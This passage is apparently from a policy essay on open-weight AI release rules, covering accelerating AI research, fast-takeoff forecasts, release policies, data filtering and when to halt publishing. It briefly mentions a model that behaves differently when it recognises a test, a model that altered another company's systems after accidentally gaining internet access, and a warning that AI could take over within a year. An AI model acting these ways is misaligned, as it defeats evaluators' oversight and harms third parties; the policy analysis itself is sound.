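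Even if the estimate is right, a single doubling of the pace is not a fast takeoff. A four-month lag would then equal eight months of progress at the old rate. It matters more whether the acceleration can cause further acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out when it could, two months before METR's report. They asked when AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Better AI makes research more productive, research produces more efficient training methods, and those methods produce better AI. The loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large, which requires:

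return to research × research gained from better AI × AI gained from better methods > 1

In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They estimated the last term at 6.5 from past models, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's index. A 15% gain adds about one more point, so one extra point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

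Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers had said Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point would produce only a little more than half of another, so the acceleration would fade without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they believe the productivity gain per point is rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

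Sceptics expect limits to appear first. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI could automate only short parts of the research process, that each improvement was getting harder to find, and that faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises these arguments. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration yet, but METR's estimate now challenges that point. The other objections remain serious, because a company with unlimited AI researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

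The acceleration is hard to see from outside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that public models alone could be consistent with one jump in ability and otherwise steady progress, and that the faster trend shows up in unreleased models. A government that waited a year to learn which takeoff was happening would need access to the companies' internal results, because public benchmarks might give the answer too late.

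Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events:

- In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029.
- In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.
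- After METR's report, the researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

None of these is a direct forecast of a fast takeoff, because an AI that could build its own successor might still improve slowly if chips were scarce. But the range is wide enough to test the worked example. If a release added the full loss of 40, even the superforecasters' 8% would be just enough to favour waiting. If it added only 4, publishing now would still be the best choice at 20% and even at 40%. Two officials who disagreed about takeoff speed could therefore agree on a particular release once they knew how much it added to what was already public.

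## Which release policies hold up in both cases?

A company that builds a product on an open model wants some confidence that a better version will follow. DoorDash, for instance, can't replace some of its models quickly, so it has reason to avoid a supplier that could stop releasing models without notice. But a developer that promises to release its next model is less free to withhold that model if it turns out to be dangerous.

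The conflict is milder if a laboratory commits to release dates but not to particular models. It could promise a release every six months and use test results to choose between a near-frontier model and a small one. Customers would know that another version was coming, but not how good it would be.

### Five rules for publishing

A release policy has to work whether takeoff is slow or fast, and also if Beijing ends Chinese releases. The table compares five policies that an American laboratory or government might adopt.

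| Rule | Adoption it can win | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | If Chinese releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish frontier models at once | Almost any developer, including makers of demanding products | Large gains, but defenders lose their head start and the laboratory loses revenue | Rivals and attackers get every advance immediately | Each release adds everything above the old Chinese models |
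| Publish only small models | People with modest hardware or routine work | Low risk and a moderate gain | Small models could become dangerous within months | Large Chinese models have no replacement |
| Publish a fixed number of months behind the frontier | Depends on whether the delay is shorter than the Chinese lag | Defenders get notice, and the laboratory gets a period of exclusive sales | Each release is far more capable than the last | Releases soon pass the best Chinese model |
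| Match the best public model | Customers who prefer an American model of equal quality | Adds little danger, but never leads | Adds little, but follows Chinese laboratories past any danger line | Releases stop improving |
| Publish whatever passes a capability test | Most developers, as long as strong models pass | Works if the tests are reliable | Releases end when models fail, if the tests keep up | Works as before |

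### Brooks's case for publishing at the frontier

Ben Brooks argued for open models at the frontier in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI had just released gpt-oss openly, two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Brooks thought American companies were settling into a pattern of keeping their stronger models closed. If this continued, he wrote, workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies, a situation he called "digital feudalism". He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost.

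Brooks also points out that others besides a model's developer can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can control what they supply. He objects to laws that exempt models below a certain size or training cost, because a developer whose open model passes the limit faces uncertain liability for what strangers do with it.

These outside defences are most useful in a slow takeoff, when a DNA supplier could have several years to improve its checks. In a fast takeoff, it might have only weeks. Some of Brooks's evidence is also out of date. He wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is hard to reconcile with GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox.

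Brooks doesn't think developers should publish everything. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or UK AISI, and document their reasons for publishing. That would give governments early warning, but developers would still decide whether to publish.

### Small models and old models

Publishing only small models would serve a large market, since small models account for most downloads. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release "analog" models, scaled-down versions of their large ones.

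Size is a poor measure of danger, however. GLM-5.3 has about a ninth as many weights as Kimi K3, yet it scored much higher at writing exploits, at least in its maker's own tests. A size limit that was safe one year could let a dangerous model through the next, or within months in a fast takeoff. Small American models would also be a poor backup if China stopped releasing its models. Beijing's draft export rules target very large or top-ranked models, so officials would probably hold back the ones that small American models can't replace.

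A fixed delay would be more predictable. The laboratory could sell its model exclusively for a known period, and defenders would have the same period to prepare. But Chinese open models trail the frontier by only about four months in general ability. An American laboratory that published six-month-old models would usually be two months behind them, so Cursor's maker would have little reason to switch. With a three-month delay, the laboratory would lead the Chinese models by a month, but attackers could also download a model that was a month more advanced. Any delay short enough to win the most demanding developers on general ability would also advance the open frontier.

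In a fast takeoff, a six-month delay would still give defenders six months' notice of each new ability, but they would have to prepare for many new threats at once. Because the delay is fixed, the developer would also have to release the model after six months even if tests in the second month showed that it could guide a novice through making a virus.

The same delay would be riskier if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing. Suppose they stopped when their best open model was four months behind the frontier. An American laboratory that published six-month-old models would pass that model after two months. A year after the Chinese laboratories stopped, its latest release would be ten months of progress ahead of the best Chinese open model.

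### Matching the best public model

Thinking Machines Lab used a version of the matching rule for its Inkling models. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Those versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the company published Inkling's weights.

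Thinking Machines considers such a result important but not sufficient. It also asked whether Inkling made harmful skills easier to use, for example because it accepts images and audio or is easy to customise.

A laboratory whose models are only as capable as Chinese ones could still attract customers by making its models more secure. The Manhattan Institute reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

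The rule works better if evaluators apply it to each dangerous skill rather than to general ability. An American model could then be better than Kimi K3 at summarising support calls as long as it was no better at writing exploits. Because test scores are uncertain, a series of releases could still increase dangerous skills in small steps.

The greatest weakness of matching is that it depends on Chinese decisions. If a Chinese laboratory published a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the policy would allow an American laboratory to publish one too. If Chinese releases stopped, the policy would allow American releases to improve only at ordinary work.

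### A fixed limit on dangerous skills

A capability test compares the model with a limit set in advance, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology. The limit stays the same whatever China does. The test doesn't require predicting takeoff speed, because releases would stop once new models exceeded the limit, whether that took five years or five months.

The rule depends on accurate testing, but a test measures only what the tester got the model to do. Users may later get more from the model with better tools or further training. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks, and after release users can double the length of the tasks a model can complete. The release limit would then have to be 20 hours. In a fast takeoff, evaluators might also have no time to design tests for new abilities.

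If a Chinese release exceeded the limit, an American developer would have to decide whether to match it. In cybersecurity, the developer would have a case for doing so, since defenders need good models and attackers would already have one. The case is weaker in biology, where defence takes much longer and an American release could undermine any attempt to persuade Beijing to stop.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

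In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute proposed protecting American laboratories from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want this protection from Congress so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. Just Security explains that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let technical staff contact their counterparts at rival companies about security. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* calls publishing the models an obligation, but it would apply only to laboratories that claimed the protection.

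The plan would make it harder for a company such as Meta to abandon open weights when its business changed, and it would let customers plan for the next version. It might still have to address licences, because an American model released on schedule but with restrictive terms could lose to Qwen. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

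Gupta, Fuller and Speer want American open-weight models to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without threatening their makers' intellectual property. They believe there is a zone where all three are possible, "even if it is narrow". But the aims conflict, because rivals can distil a published model without limit. A laboratory therefore protects its secrets best by publishing a weaker model, which is less likely to beat Chinese models such as Kimi.

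The zone could also close. Suppose the best Chinese open model completes 10-hour tasks, and evaluators consider any model that completes 40-hour tasks too dangerous to publish. An American release has to fall between those levels. If Chinese models doubled their task length every seven months, they would reach the 40-hour limit in 14 months, which leaves time for two American releases on a six-month schedule. If they doubled it every month, the zone would close in two months, before the first release was due. If Beijing halted Chinese releases, the zone would stay open, but each American release would add more to what attackers could use.

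Task length is only a rough stand-in for danger, and the zone is wider if a model can be excellent at ordinary work without being dangerous. The zone plausibly exists for now, because Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in general ability but was far behind them at writing exploits. A schedule still needs an exception, because without one a laboratory would sooner or later have to break its promise or publish a model that had failed its evaluation. A small model could serve as the fallback.

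### Releases in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose options between publishing a model and withholding it. Developers would open each model in proportion to how safe they can show it to be. Most models would remain freely available. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, as with UK Biobank's medical data. Others could work with it in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

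One proposal is for AI safety institutes to set release thresholds, because companies currently reach incompatible decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek updated its open R1 model that month, and by July the new version was ahead of Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that R1 was as dangerous, but nobody had applied the same risk test to both models.

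Medical databases are an imperfect precedent because a single approved researcher can make a model's weights permanently public by leaking them. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages, so that the developer keeps the weights for longer. A few defenders could use a model first, over a monitored connection, and then the public could. Customers could also fine-tune it on the developer's servers. The developer would publish the weights last, if the evidence supported it. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage because it sells such a service, called Tinker. The service would give Airbnb some of the flexibility it wants, but it wouldn't let Orange run a model on its own machines, and the US government could still order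 Thinking Machines to cut off foreign users.

Releasing a model in stages would be very useful in a slow takeoff, when each stage could last for months and show how people misuse the model. In a fast takeoff, the model might be obsolete before it reached the last stage, which would reduce adoption somewhat but do little harm. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, or what should keep it from advancing.

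### Who could run the tests

The US government already has staff who can test open models. CAISI, for example, evaluated GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But no federal rule requires an American developer to submit a model before publishing its weights. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to set criteria for which models should undergo such tests.

The White House instead left open models out of the voluntary framework it showed companies on 4 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced closed models would give the government 30 days to review them before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though the framework doesn't clearly define which models qualify. One reason for the exemption may be that the framework depends on voluntary cooperation, which Washington can't expect from Chinese laboratories. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework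 was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", but that doesn't explain why it should leave out American open models.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the government still hadn't published the framework it finalised in August, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had made the change.

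As first presented, the framework gave more scrutiny to models that developers can withdraw than to models they can't. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* uses Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, to illustrate the problem. During a cybersecurity test, a tester's mistake gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model, but Meta could still fix or withdraw it.

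The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could go ahead. That might be tolerable for a closed model, because CAISI could finish its work after launch and the developer could respond. For open weights, a missed deadline should delay the release. The government would then have to give CAISI enough staff, or slow testing could become the unofficial ban that Brooks fears.

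Industry might also regulate itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but it would let companies that make money from open models, or lose money to them, help set the limits.

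### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Every rule in the table would work better if developers could publish a model that was good at ordinary work but lacked knowledge of weapons. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't achieve this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. Other researchers have tried to erase knowledge from finished models, but critics say the methods damage useful abilities or that determined users can recover what was erased.

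Filtering removes dangerous documents before training, so the model never learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models of about 7 billion weights. The models did much worse on tests of that knowledge and no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by earlier methods.

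The result is promising, but the protection has a large gap. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker could paste in the right papers or connect the model to a search tool. The models were also far smaller than Muse Spark Open. Thinking Machines warns that a more capable model might infer the information that the filter removed, which would make filtering less dependable as AI advances.

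Filtering training data probably suits biology best. Thinking Machines points out that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific protocols, conditions and results, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking depends more on a general understanding of code, so a filter strict enough to remove hacking ability might also make the model useless for programming.

Modular training, which Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio worked on in 2026, is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. If it works on large models, one training run could produce a full version that stays on the developer's servers for approved users and a reduced version for the public. The developer would still have to recognise dangerous material during training, and removing the part would leave behind any dangerous knowledge that had spread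 to the rest of the model. Developers should therefore test the reduced version by trying to restore the missing skills, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

### When to stop publishing

Stopping prevents only the next release, so the warning has to come before a dangerous model is public. Several observations should lead a laboratory or government to hold back:

- In tests, a version of the model without safeguards gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One credible result should be enough to stop that release.
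- Evaluators can no longer measure a dangerous skill, because the model passes every test they have or behaves differently when it recognises one.
- Attackers with open models exploit published software fixes faster than most users can install them. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks suggest that this is becoming possible, so there is already a case for holding back American models that are better at writing exploits.
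- Evaluators with access to companies' internal data find that AI research keeps accelerating. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed is an early warning, and a second doubling would be a much stronger one.

If Chinese releases stopped, that would be a reason to review any model approved only because a Chinese equivalent was expected soon, but not a reason to stop publishing models below a fixed limit.

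A government could see some of these signs in time, but acting on them would be harder. The June order to suspend Fable came quickly enough for a hosted model but would have been too late if the weights had been published. A government without the legal power to issue such an order might need months to turn a warning into a binding rule. That might be quick enough in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the government would need to have the power already.

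Congress is considering one such power, an emergency shutdown authority in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. Mowshowitz discusses it in *AI #179 Part 2*. He had not studied the whole bill, but he worried that one Commerce Department official would control enforcement, and that nobody else could act if that official didn't want to. For open models, the government would also need the power to delay publication.

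Laboratories could act faster than Congress by announcing in advance the conditions under which they would stop publishing weights. Customers would then know what could interrupt releases, and a halt would look less like a change in commercial strategy. Each laboratory would still worry about losing developers to a rival that kept publishing. If several agreed to stop together, they could face an antitrust case, because courts might treat the agreement as competitors restricting output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* identifies this risk for agreements to slow AI development and finds that existing law offers only partial protection. If Congress adopted the Manhattan Institute's trade, it could extend the antitrust protection to joint decisions to stop publishing.
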